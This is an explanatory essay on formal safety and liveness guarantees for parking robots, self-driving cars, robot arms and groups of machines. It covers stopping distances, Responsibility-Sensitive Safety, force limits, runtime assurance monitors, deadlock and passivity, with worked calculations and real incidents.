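The property in the table has to allow some collisions. If a person runs into a parked car with its engine off, no driving software could have prevented the collision. A car with more capable software might try to dodge, but other cars could box it in. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by traffic, which cannot ensure that none of the others hits it. To rule out every collision, an owner would have to control everybody who comes near the car, for example by locking it in an empty garage.

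Guaranteeing that no harm occurs is different from guaranteeing that a machine does not cause harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye aim for the second. Their car should never help cause an accident, and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, for example by keeping a minimum following distance. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this aim but describes a guarantee that covers only the next one or two seconds.

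The second promise depends on what counts as causing harm. Mitsch and colleagues define four versions for robots:

- **Static safety.** The robot never hits anything stationary, since it would be to blame for every such collision.
- **Passive safety.** The robot has always stopped before a moving obstacle hits it. This is the property in the table.
- **Passive friendly safety.** The robot also leaves others enough room to avoid it.
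- **Passive orientation safety.** The robot answers only for the directions it is responsible for watching, such as the front and sides. Anyone who hits it from behind is responsible for that collision.

A stronger guarantee usually rests on more assumptions. A robot with only passive safety could pull out in front of a cyclist and stop. A friendly robot has to leave the cyclist enough room to stop, so its designers must make assumptions about the cyclist's reactions and brakes as well as the cyclist's speed. A cyclist travelling at 3 metres per second who takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 3 metres to stop.

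Jilk (2016) objects in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that a rule such as "do not be the cause of a human's death" only shifts the problem to defining "cause". After the Cruise collision, for example, people could argue at length about whether the human driver or the late-braking robotaxi caused the second impact. Koopman's proposal that the car should need human permission before moving again leaves much less to argue about, because it avoids the word "cause".

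### The machine that never moves

The property in the table is a safety property, meaning that a specified bad thing never happens. A robot bolted to the floor satisfies it. Jilk similarly points out that good behaviour is easy to prove for an agent that never does anything.

To be useful, the robot also needs a liveness property, meaning that some specified good thing eventually happens, such as the customer getting the car back. Liveness alone is as easy to achieve as safety alone if the robot can drive at full speed and ignore whatever is in the way, but achieving both is difficult.

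Sifakis similarly divides a machine's goals into invariant and transient ones. Invariant goals, such as avoiding collisions, always apply. Transient goals, such as completing a parking manoeuvre or charging a battery to 80 percent, end when the machine reaches them. He argues that a machine has to pursue both kinds together, because invariant goals do not ensure progress and transient goals do not prevent harm. The two kinds correspond closely to safety and liveness, but not exactly, because one of his invariant goals is to keep performance above a threshold, which the bolted robot would fail to do.

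Liveness is usually harder to guarantee because other parties can prevent it. A teenager could step into every new route the robot plans. Mitsch and colleagues therefore specify how much obstruction a robot has to cope with. For example, it may have to handle somebody crossing its path but not being trapped in a corner. They also look for conflicting goals, such as one robot wanting to stay in a space that another has to reach, and they define progress, because a detour may take the robot away from its destination for a while. The two parking robots that wait for each other in the aisle never arrive, even though they are safe by the table's definition.

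"Eventually" is also hard to test, because a customer who has waited an hour cannot show that the car will never come. If the promise sets a deadline of ten minutes, the customer can show that it was broken once that time has passed. Missing the deadline is a specified bad thing, so the promise is then technically a safety property, and the bolted robot fails it.

A machine can also do harm by standing still, as Waymo cars did when they blocked junctions during San Francisco's power cut. Stopping is therefore a poor definition of safety unless the designers also say where the machine may stop.

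### Proof and probability

A proof about the parking robot, like the one about the one-way garage, holds for every run of the model, but we still have to test whether the model is realistic.

A probabilistic guarantee allows failures but limits how often they happen. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, recommend stating two numbers:

Pr over the data [ Pr over trips [ the robot keeps its promise ] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

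Here α is the largest acceptable share of trips on which the robot fails to behave as promised, and δ is the accepted risk that the data supporting the claim were misleading. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent trips without a failure support a claim with α at 0.1 percent and δ at 5 percent. A garage with 1,000 trips a day could still average one failure a day without contradicting that claim.

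The two kinds of guarantee often mix. If the robot's sensors are accurate to within 20 centimetres, the robot can keep an extra 20 centimetres away and the proof still holds. If the sensors are that accurate only 99.9 percent of the time, the proof covers only those times.

### Asimov's First Law

The best-known proposal for a general guarantee is the three laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in his 1942 story "Runaround". The first forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes the laws as a literary device for exposing the flaws of such a system, but researchers still use them as a test case.

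The first half of the law resembles the property in the table, but taken literally, it would forbid a car from braking suddenly, even to avoid a crash, because the passengers might get whiplash.

A robot bolted in place can't be relied on to obey the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. If somebody leaves a child in a parked car on a hot day, the child will come to harm unless the robot does something. To obey the law, a robot has to predict what will happen if it acts and if it doesn't, which is the kind of prediction a guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

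*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a series of thought experiments about a runaway trolley. A villain is about to switch it onto a track where people are working, and the only way to stop her is to shoot her. In one version, she is about to change her mind. In another, the switch has rusted and she can't move it. In both cases the shot would injure her needlessly, but neither a human nor a robot could have known that.

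In the last version, the villain has written control software for the switch, and a robot has to decide whether it will ever send a trolley towards the workers. The robot can read all the code. Englert and colleagues use the halting problem to prove that no program can get this right in every case. They admit that this example is artificial, and the missing information in the earlier ones is a much more common problem.

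Engineers have nevertheless built robots of this kind. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a robot predicts that a person is walking towards danger and looks for points where it could intercept them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a "consequence engine" that rules out actions by giving large penalties to predicted violations of Asimov's laws, with the largest for the first law. The paper calls the robot's resulting sense of ethics "extremely fragile". Asimov himself saw a related weakness. In his novel *The Naked Sun*, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites, robots break the laws without knowing it.

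It is possible to prove that an engine chooses a robot's actions correctly from its forecasts of their outcomes. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a check of one such engine, using four abstract actions and four possible outcomes, in which either the human or the robot fell into a hole or had a collision. A program checked the engine's beliefs and selections for every combination of outcomes. This tested the engine's choices, but its forecasts could still be wrong.

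In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) aim to prove only that a machine never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe, whatever information its sensors supply. This is useful for checking whether a machine would make the same decisions as a human operator with the same information. Jilk objects that such proofs cover intentions, not actions or their consequences. Cruise's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over. If it had also classified pulling over as safe, it would have satisfied Dennis and colleagues' property while dragging the woman along the road.

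Designers can keep part of the second half of Asimov's First Law by narrowing it. For example, they could promise that the robot will call an attendant within ten seconds if its sensors detect movement inside a parked car. They can keep this promise even if the robot can't predict what will happen to a child in the car.

### Promising only one's own behaviour

The narrower version also follows the basic rule of promise theory, which Mark Burgess proposed in 2004. Burgess states it in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026): "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A garage owner who promises that nobody will get hurt breaks this rule, because the promise covers every visitor's behaviour.

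In promise theory, a promise affects another party only to the extent that the party accepts what is offered. Suppose a robot stops for anyone who raises a hand. If the staff know this and the customers don't, only the staff can rely on it.

A conditional promise requires more. If the robot promises to return a car by six o'clock provided the gate is open, the gate's operator also has to promise to open it, the robot has to accept that promise, and the customer has to know that the robot depends on it. Otherwise the customer may think the robot has promised to return the car whatever happens.

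Burgess also argues that the party receiving a promise has the final say over the outcome and should plan for the promise to fail, for instance with a second supplier. This is sensible advice for a company renting computers from AWS, but it suits pedestrians and cats poorly, since they never accepted a promise from the robot and cannot choose a different robot. Burgess does separate the recipient's responsibility to plan for failure from moral blame, which he leaves to social norms and the law.

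He writes that "guarantees are impossible" when one party relies on another, so users must allow for failure. This is a good reason to distrust unconditional guarantees, but a conditional guarantee, which promises a property only while stated assumptions hold, can still be true.

### What guarantees for physical machines assume

Li and colleagues examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 about machines that combine software with physical parts. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and labelled each with one or more types. They describe an assumption as a bridge between a model and the real machine. A proof shows that the model has some property, and the real machine has it too if the assumptions are true of the machine and its surroundings.

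More than half of the assumption labels (53.8 percent) were about the model, such as how it simplified the machine. Another 19 percent were about external constraints, including other parties, and 18.7 percent were about physical matters such as braking limits and starting positions. Only 8.5 percent were about sensing and perception, and assumptions about human behaviour were among the rarest.

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, at 27 percent, but safety guarantees seldom came with assumptions about how reliably the machine perceived its surroundings, which is a serious gap. It is easy to state that the parking robot's sensors locate everyone nearby, but the same assumption would have been false for the cat under the Waymo car. Li and colleagues cite a better example, a proof that specifies how many measurements a system can miss out of any given number in a row. An engineer can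 check that condition against the machine's records.

Many safety guarantees also hold only if the machine starts in a suitable state. The proofs by Mitsch and colleagues, for example, assume that the robot starts at rest. They don't cover a robot that is rolling towards a wall when someone switches on the software.

The survey probably understates how often engineers make assumptions about people, because it excluded research on human-machine interaction. Some papers may also have omitted assumptions to save space. But a user who has only the published guarantee cannot check an unstated assumption.

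### Whether a conditional promise is empty

A guarantee that a robot is "safe if the assumptions hold" is informative even when nobody knows whether they hold, as long as there is a rough estimate of how often each one fails. If the proof is correct, the robot can be unsafe only on a trip when at least one assumption fails, so the chance of an unsafe trip is no greater than the sum of the assumptions' individual chances of failing.

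Suppose we estimate from the garage's records that the brakes are too weak on one trip in 100,000, the sensors miss somebody on one in 10,000, and somebody nearby runs faster than 3 metres per second on one in 1,000. Then the moving robot will touch a person on at most about 1.1 trips in 1,000. The true figure is probably much lower, because most people who run past a robot don't run into it.

The calculation also shows the owner what to fix, because nearly all the risk comes from the assumption about running speed. If the robot allows for people moving at 5 metres per second, it has to keep 3.35 metres away. If people exceed that speed on only one trip in 100,000, the limit falls to about 1.2 trips in 10,000, and most of the remaining risk comes from the sensors.

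The owner can also check whether the assumptions still hold while the robot is working. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should gain more freedom only when each requirement for its safe operation has a measurable signal, a response chosen in advance and a named person to take over the problem. In the garage, the signal could be how quickly the robot slows down each time it brakes. If it slows too gradually, the robot could halve its speed and alert the shift supervisor.

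The sceptic is right about assumptions that nobody has noticed, like the one that kangaroos exposed in Volvo's software. Engineers can't estimate how often an assumption fails if they don't know they have made it. A written list of the known assumptions still helps after an accident, because investigators can check each one against what happened. If every assumption on the list held and the robot still hit somebody, either the proof is wrong or the list is incomplete.

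## Guarantees one machine can keep by itself

The parking robot can control its own speed, distance and force, but not a running child or a sleeping cat. Engineers can build useful guarantees on these three quantities, although each guarantee still needs some assumption about the surroundings.

### Stopping before contact

In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) aim for passive safety, which means the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. They follow the principle "better guarantee less than guarantee nothing".

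Suppose the parking robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A child nearby can run at 2 metres per second.

1. The robot covers 0.3 metres before it starts to brake.
2. Braking takes 0.75 seconds and another 0.56 metres, so the robot needs 0.86 metres and 0.95 seconds in total.
3. The child can cover 1.9 metres in that time.
4. The robot therefore has to start stopping when the child is 2.76 metres away.

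For a robot with speed *v*, braking *b* and reaction time *t*, and a person with top speed *V*, the distance is

*v*² ÷ 2*b* + *V* × *v* ÷ *b* + *t* × (*v* + *V*)

*SafeGuardPF* (2016) gives a formally verified version that also allows for a robot speeding up when the danger appears. If the robot could accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during its reaction time, the distance would rise to 3.14 metres. The verified version then adds a margin of about 41 percent, because the proof measures distance along two axes instead of in a straight line.

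Bouraine and colleagues also account for what the robot cannot detect. Their software treats every point at the edge of the robot's view as an object that could move at top speed in any direction. If a parked van hides everything beyond a point 1 metre away, our robot has to slow to 0.46 metres per second. If the hidden area begins 0.4 metres away, the robot can't move at all, because a child could cover that distance before the robot began to brake.

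At each step, the software considers only moves that leave the robot at least one way to brake without a collision. If it finds no such move, it continues the braking manoeuvre it found in the previous step. A robot that starts at rest can therefore keep the guarantee indefinitely.

In one simulation, 22 objects moved at up to 15 metres per second without avoiding anything. Over several runs, the robot was at rest in every collision. This is a useful check of the software, but all the simulated objects stayed within the speed limit it assumes. In another simulation, a moving object moved towards a fixed one with the robot between them. The robot slowed down, reversed, ran out of room and stopped, and the object hit it after seven seconds. The guarantee held, but a passenger would still have been in a collision. Bouraine and colleagues admit that their software plans only one step ahead, so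 the robot can end up in a collision that better planning would have avoided.

They also assume that the robot can sense the area it occupies, which was not true of the car that ran over KitKat.

### Keeping a following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the 2017 model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, assumes that the car in front will not brake harder than a stated limit or roll backwards. A car that allowed for every possible movement of the vehicle in front would hardly get anywhere on a busy road.

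In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as the limit allows. The car behind takes *t* seconds to respond and may be accelerating at a rate *a* all that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. If its starting speed is *v*, it covers

*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b*

before it stops. A leader with speed *u* and maximum braking *B* covers *u*² ÷ 2*B*. The safe gap is the difference between the two distances:

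gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because the leader brakes harder. Once the two cars have the same speed, the gap can only shrink until both stop.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car behind responds in 0.5 seconds, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4, while the leader can brake at 8. Then

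gap = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

That is about two seconds of driving, close to the rule that many learner drivers memorise.

Whenever the gap falls below the safe minimum, the car behind must respond within *t* seconds and brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each dangerous period starts from a gap that was only just safe, so this response ends it without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this with a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and then turned the model into code to test in simulation.

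The rule is also easy to apply in traffic, because a car can calculate a limit on its acceleration for each nearby car separately and obey the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would not work if the rule also required the car in front to speed up whenever another car approached quickly from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

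The guarantee fails if the leader hits a wall and stops dead. The car behind then needs a gap of 65.4 metres instead of 40.4, because the leader no longer travels 25 metres while braking. With a gap of 40.4 metres and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car behind would hit the leader at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops with about 2.6 metres to spare. A broken assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't make a crash certain, so a car should brake as hard as it can in an emergency, not just at the minimum rate in the formula.

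A company could have its cars always keep a 65.4-metre gap to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly. With 5-metre cars, a full lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Other drivers would probably also cut into such a long gap.

Cut-ins already make the shorter gap hard to maintain. Alhuraish and colleagues found a median gap of 7.58 metres when drivers cut in ahead of Waymo's cars. With the braking figures above and both cars at the same speed, that gap is safe only up to about 23 km/h. RSS has a separate rule against cutting in recklessly, which determines who is to blame, but the car behind can only brake and wait for the gap to grow.

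### Limiting the force of a contact

A robot that hands tools to people has to come close to them. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots in shared workplaces. One of its methods permits contact as long as the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body.

We can estimate the force of a bump by treating the person's body as a spring. If the robot's moving parts have mass *m*, the part of the body it hits has effective mass *M* and stiffness *k*, and they meet at speed *v*, then

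force = *v* × √(*k* × *m* × *M* ÷ (*m* + *M*))

If a brief bump to the chest is allowed to reach 280 newtons, and the chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts can travel at up to 0.48 metres per second. A parking robot that weighs 2,000 kilograms with its load can travel at up to 0.28 metres per second. The robot is a hundred times heavier, but its limit is more than half the arm's because the formula uses the combined mass *m* × *M* ÷ (*m* + *M*), which can never exceed the chest's 40 kilograms. The combined mass is about 13 kilograms for the arm and 39 for the robot. Padding that halves the stiffness would raise the robot's limit to 0.40 metres per second.

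At 1.5 metres per second, the unpadded robot would hit with more than five times the permitted force, so it still needs the stopping distance. But a force limit could let it move forward slowly where passive safety would keep it stationary, such as 30 centimetres from a standing person.

The spring calculation works only if the person can move away. If the robot pins somebody against a wall, the force depends mostly on how hard its motors keep pushing, and the ISO specification treats this case separately. A sharp edge can injure at a force that would be harmless from a flat surface. The specification's limits come largely from tests of when adult volunteers began to feel pain, so they are weak evidence of what is safe for toddlers and no evidence of what is safe for hedgehogs. A mower can nudge a hedgehog gently and then injure it with its blades.

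### The switching rule in runtime assurance

These limits are simple enough to check, but a modern robot's main software is often too complex. Runtime assurance adds a simple, checked monitor that takes control from the main software before the robot crosses a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller for normal work, a safety controller for emergencies and a decision module that chooses between them.

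*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state admissible if it violates no safety condition. A state is recoverable if the safety controller could take over from there and keep every later state admissible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because no controller could prevent the crash.

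*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula. In words:

- If the complex controller's command would leave the machine in a recoverable state at the next check, carry it out.
- Otherwise, use the safety controller's command.

Suppose our robot is approaching a wall at 1.5 metres per second and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. The robot needs 0.56 metres to stop. At 0.75 metres from the wall, another tenth of a second at the same speed would leave 0.60 metres, so the monitor lets the robot continue. At 0.60 metres, continuing would leave only 0.45 metres, so the safety controller brakes at once and the robot stops about 4 centimetres from the wall. A monitor that checked only whether the robot could stop from its present state would have let it continue at 0.60 metres, and by the next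 check the robot would have been too close to stop before the wall.

Engineers have to establish four things:

1. Every state they classify as recoverable is also admissible.
2. From any recoverable state, the safety controller keeps the machine in recoverable states.
3. The decision module switches in time, even with delays and measurement errors.
4. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and the safety controller and decision module run correctly.

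The proof doesn't involve the complex controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a company can replace the controller without repeating the proof. This is a big advantage over evidence from mileage, which a monthly software update can make out of date. Hobbs and colleagues still want engineers to have some confidence in the controller, since a monitor protects only against the dangers in its specification.

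The second item is often the hardest. Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, but for complicated machines the result tends to be overcautious. Or the machine can simulate its emergency manoeuvre before each decision. This works better when the surroundings change, but small errors matter more the further ahead the machine has to simulate.

The proof is also about a model, so the real brakes may behave differently. Mitsch and colleagues describe how to turn their proofs into monitors that check whether a running robot still fits the model.

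### A rescue over Arizona

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit warned the student about his altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted "two recover" over the radio three times.

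The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over around the time of the third call. It rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of its fall, the aircraft would have covered 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

The complex controller in this case was a human pilot, and the switching rule worked even though he was unconscious. But one rescue can't show how often the system fails, and the ground is easier to avoid than most obstacles because it doesn't move. Fighter pilots also fly low on purpose, so a system that interfered too early would annoy them. Hobbs and colleagues say engineers should aim to avoid such nuisance interventions, and they also consider whether people should be able to switch a system off, which would remove its protection.

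### Monitors for learned controllers

Because the proof does not depend on the complex controller, runtime assurance suits controllers that nobody can verify, including those that learned their behaviour from data. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operations work in which learned agents propose actions and a rules engine chooses between those actions and a fallback of validated software, such as a detect-and-avoid algorithm.

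A fallback is much less useful if it has the same fault as the software it replaces. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about digital controls is a software error that every identical copy shares. The established defence is to use different designs. If the parking robot's second controller relies on the same cameras and image recognition as the first, it may fail to detect the same child, even if its braking works perfectly.

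Perception is therefore the weak point of monitors that protect people. A distance sensor can measure the distance to a wall, but finding a person often requires a learned component. Li and colleagues surveyed papers on guarantees, including 25 on runtime assurance, and found that researchers across the whole survey rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its readings are missing, too uncertain or inconsistent, instead of passing on its best guess as a fact. This is good advice, but their paper is a research agenda and does not test whether such components can do this reliably.

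A machine that avoids every collision may still end up stranded. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that runtime assurance usually protects the vehicle from immediate dangers, and adds a check that the mission can still be completed after a command. Suppose a parking robot has enough charge for 200 metres and its charger is 150 metres away. A detour that takes it 60 metres further from the charger may be safe at every moment, but the robot will run out of power in an aisle. A monitor that also checks the mission would reject the detour.

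### Rules for situations nobody listed

A monitor needs a limit to enforce, and designers can't write a separate limit for every situation. Marron and colleagues suggest giving machines rules that use abstract concepts, such as "when sensing danger, get away" or "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down".

Designers then define which sensor readings count as danger or as a situation the machine has not understood, and what each response means for a particular machine. The response "slow down" may mean reducing speed on a motorway, but a delivery vehicle on a factory floor might stop immediately. To get away from danger, a car on a city street could make a U-turn and the factory vehicle could reverse.

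One rule can therefore cover a scooter, a snake and a fallen ceiling tile, even if the machine has no category for any of them. Marron and colleagues also want machines to learn more about the things they encounter. A delivery vehicle blocked by a large object could look up similar pictures online and prod the object gently to check whether it is an empty box. Prodding is fairly safe if the vehicle respects a force limit, though there may be a child in the box.

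Some rules use other people as a source of information. If a car's lane is empty and the next lane has a long queue, the car should probably join the queue, because the drivers in it may know that the empty lane is blocked. A machine should also notice when it is repeating itself. Unlike a fly that keeps hitting the same window, a robot could record that an action has failed and try something else.

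Marron and colleagues present these sensible principles as a preliminary list, drawn from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop. They do not test whether machines that follow the principles cope better than machines that don't.

### When stopping is dangerous

Engineers often choose a controlled stop as the fallback state, the condition a machine enters when it cannot continue safely. Stopping is usually right in a quiet garage, but it is a poor choice on a railway crossing, in a burning building or in front of a tsunami. A stopped machine can also block others, as happened during San Francisco's power cut.

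Suppose a car stops in its lane on a motorway, just beyond a bend. A driver behind is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so she needs 120 metres to stop. If the bend hides the stopped car until she is 100 metres away, she hits it at about 56 km/h. If the car had slowed to 10 metres per second and kept moving, she would have needed a gap of only about 63 metres to match its speed without hitting it.

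This stop would satisfy passive safety, since the car was at rest when she hit it, but not passive friendly safety, which requires the car to leave her enough room to brake. Even a car that leaves enough room can't ensure that she brakes.

Stopping can also prolong an injury. A robot arm that has pinned somebody against a wall should release the pressure, not lock in place. But the Cruise robotaxi needed to stay still with the woman under it, because any movement was dangerous until someone had checked beneath the car.

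Some machines cannot stay safe by stopping, but Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can circle at a safe height and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. For a car, engineers could count stopping in a dangerous place as a violation of a safety condition. A state would then be recoverable only if the car could still reach a safe place to stop, so the car would not enter a railway crossing unless there was room on the far side. The guarantee would be more useful, but it would again depend on assumptions about other people, because somebody could take that space while the car was crossing.

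### Who decides that a situation is "not understood"

The rule to slow down works only if the machine recognises when to apply it. But a machine can choose the wrong category without indicating any uncertainty, as Cruise's software did when it classified the impact as a side collision. By Marron and colleagues' definition, nothing unexpected had happened, because the software assigned the impact to a category it already had.

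Designers could instead have the machine check for contradictions in what it detects. For example, a car could stay stopped if it had detected a person or animal close by and then lost track of them without detecting them leave. That rule might have kept the Cruise robotaxi still after its first stop. It would have helped KitKat only if the Waymo car had detected him before he went underneath, and Waymo has not said whether it did.

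A more sensitive alarm also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a robot misunderstands one situation in 10,000, and its alarm catches 99 percent of these but also goes off in 1 percent of ordinary situations. In a million situations, the robot would raise 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. If it stopped completely every time, people would soon lose patience and the company would be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive. Slowing down slightly is much less disruptive, so the robot could do that for a weak alarm and stop only when the signs were stronger or somebody was close.

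People can share the decision with the machine. Marron and colleagues say that a control centre should be able to force a vehicle to stop, and that a passer-by should be able to warn it about a danger it has not detected. Meg Brigman understood what was happening under the Waymo car but had no practical way to stop it. A button on the outside would have let her do so, although people could also use it to hold up passengers for fun. A button that holds the car for one minute and connects the person to the company's staff would limit this nuisance and still leave time to coax out a cat.

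## Guarantees for groups of machines

Robots that each meet their own guarantees can still fail as a group. Suppose four parking robots reach a crossing at the same moment, one from each direction, and all follow the rule "give way to the robot on your right". They avoid a collision, but each has another robot on its right, so all four wait indefinitely.

Engineers call this a problem of composition, meaning whether properties of the parts carry over to the whole. Safety carries over here, because a collision would require at least one robot to move in front of another. Liveness does not carry over, because the four robots' guarantees depend on one another in a circle. Each robot is guaranteed to cross after the robot on its right has gone, so none of the conditions is ever met. Tests with up to three robots would not reveal the problem, since at least one would have no robot on its right.

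### Getting the four robots across

Collision-avoidance software can cause robots to get stuck. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses robots whose software permits only movements that keep them safely apart. They stop when they are on the verge of becoming unsafe and the pull towards their goals exactly balances the safety constraint. The paper also gives a method proven to get such robots moving again, and it worked on real robots.

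Another remedy is to put a time stamp on every request to cross, as *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) describes for road vehicles. The earliest request gets priority, and serial numbers could settle ties. The robots then cannot end up waiting for each other in a circle, because the one with the earliest request does not have to wait.

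But the robots then have to communicate and agree on the time. *A-DRIVE* (2022) lists communication and clock synchronisation failures among the causes of deadlock between vehicles. It adds that vehicles on a long single-track lane may not detect each other until they are stuck.

Robots with no common signal could instead decide at random when to move. If each of the four starts forward with a probability of one quarter every second, there is a 42 percent chance each second that exactly one moves. If none or more than one moves, they all stop and try again. The chance that they are still stuck after ten seconds is about 0.4 percent.

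A good rule at the crossing may also fail in heavy traffic. *Rules of the Road* (2020) proves that vehicles following its protocol will reach their destinations, but only while traffic is sparse. If vehicles fill a whole loop of streets, they can deadlock, each waiting for the one in front. According to *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025), no method yet avoids deadlock in general, and the analysis gets exponentially harder as robots are added.

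### Machines that cannot create energy

Some guarantees do carry over to groups. One of the most useful is about energy. A machine is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received or stored. *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (2025) compares passive machines to the resistors, inductors and capacitors in a circuit, which can store or dissipate energy but not create it. *Phase-Independent Dynamic Movement Primitives With Applications to Human-Robot Co-manipulation* (2024) gives the condition as an inequality:

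*S*(end) − *S*(start) ≤ ∫ *P* d*t*

Here *S* is the stored energy, which is never negative, and *P* is the power flowing in. For a robot arm, *P* is the force a person applies multiplied by the arm's speed in that direction. If the arm starts with 1 joule stored in a spring and a person adds 3 joules by pushing it, the arm can give back at most 4 joules.

Two passive machines joined together are also passive. When we add their inequalities, any energy that passes between the machines cancels out, because it counts as a gain for one and a loss for the other. Their total stored energy can therefore rise only by what comes in from outside. We can add a third machine in the same way, without knowing how any of them works inside.

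A motor can break the condition, often because of a delay. Suppose software makes a handle behave like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, but calculates the force from the handle's position a hundredth of a second earlier. A person pushes the handle in 10 centimetres at half a metre per second, and it comes back out at the same speed. The force is about 5 newtons too weak on the way in and 5 newtons too strong on the way out, so the person puts in about 4.5 joules and gets back about 5.5. The motor adds about a joule each time, so the handle may start to shake.

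Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, applied passivity to robots that touch things whose behaviour the robots' designers don't know. They proved that, for a simple class of machines, a robot can be stable in contact with every passive object only if the robot is passive itself.

A stable system can still cause harm. Four joules is enough to move an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts at 0.63 metres per second, above the limit of 0.48 metres per second for a bump to the chest. Passivity also doesn't guarantee progress, since four robots stuck at a crossing are passive.

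### Whether people are passive

According to Hogan's *Interaction Stability*, a passive system cannot supply power indefinitely. People can supply power for hours, so the guarantee may not cover them.

Experiments at the University of Alberta suggest that whether a person is passive depends on what they are doing. Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli, in *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?*, measured the arms of people holding a device that pushed against them. Relaxed arms were passive, but whether rigid arms were passive depended on how hard the device pushed. Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli, in *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator*, found that deliberate arm movements were not entirely passive.

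Tao and Tavakoli (2014) point out in *Multilateral Haptic System Stability Analysis* that the assumption can also be too cautious. A relaxed arm absorbs energy, so it can offset a little energy added by a robot. *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) proposes estimating how much energy a person's limb can absorb, so that the robot holds back only as much as necessary. Some designers deliberately give up passivity for short periods. In *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024), a robot that helps a person move an object stiffens when its estimate of where the person wants to go becomes more certain, and it may briefly stop being passive.

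These findings weaken the guarantee about the person and the robot together, but not the guarantee about the robot alone. A passive arm gives back no more energy than it had stored plus what the person put in, however hard that person shakes it.

### Local rules that make internet routes settle

Internet networks have no conserved quantity like energy, but rules about whom they prefer can do a similar job. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, start from the business relationships between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers carry traffic between their customers free of charge. They require the following:

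1. A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
2. It tells its providers and peers only about its own destinations and its customers' routes. It tells its customers about all its routes.
3. No network is a provider of its own provider, even through a chain of other networks.

If every network complies, the routes settle from any starting point and in whatever order the networks update. The proof first shows that routes through customers settle from the bottom of the hierarchy up, because each depends only on networks further down. It then shows that the remaining routes settle from the top down.

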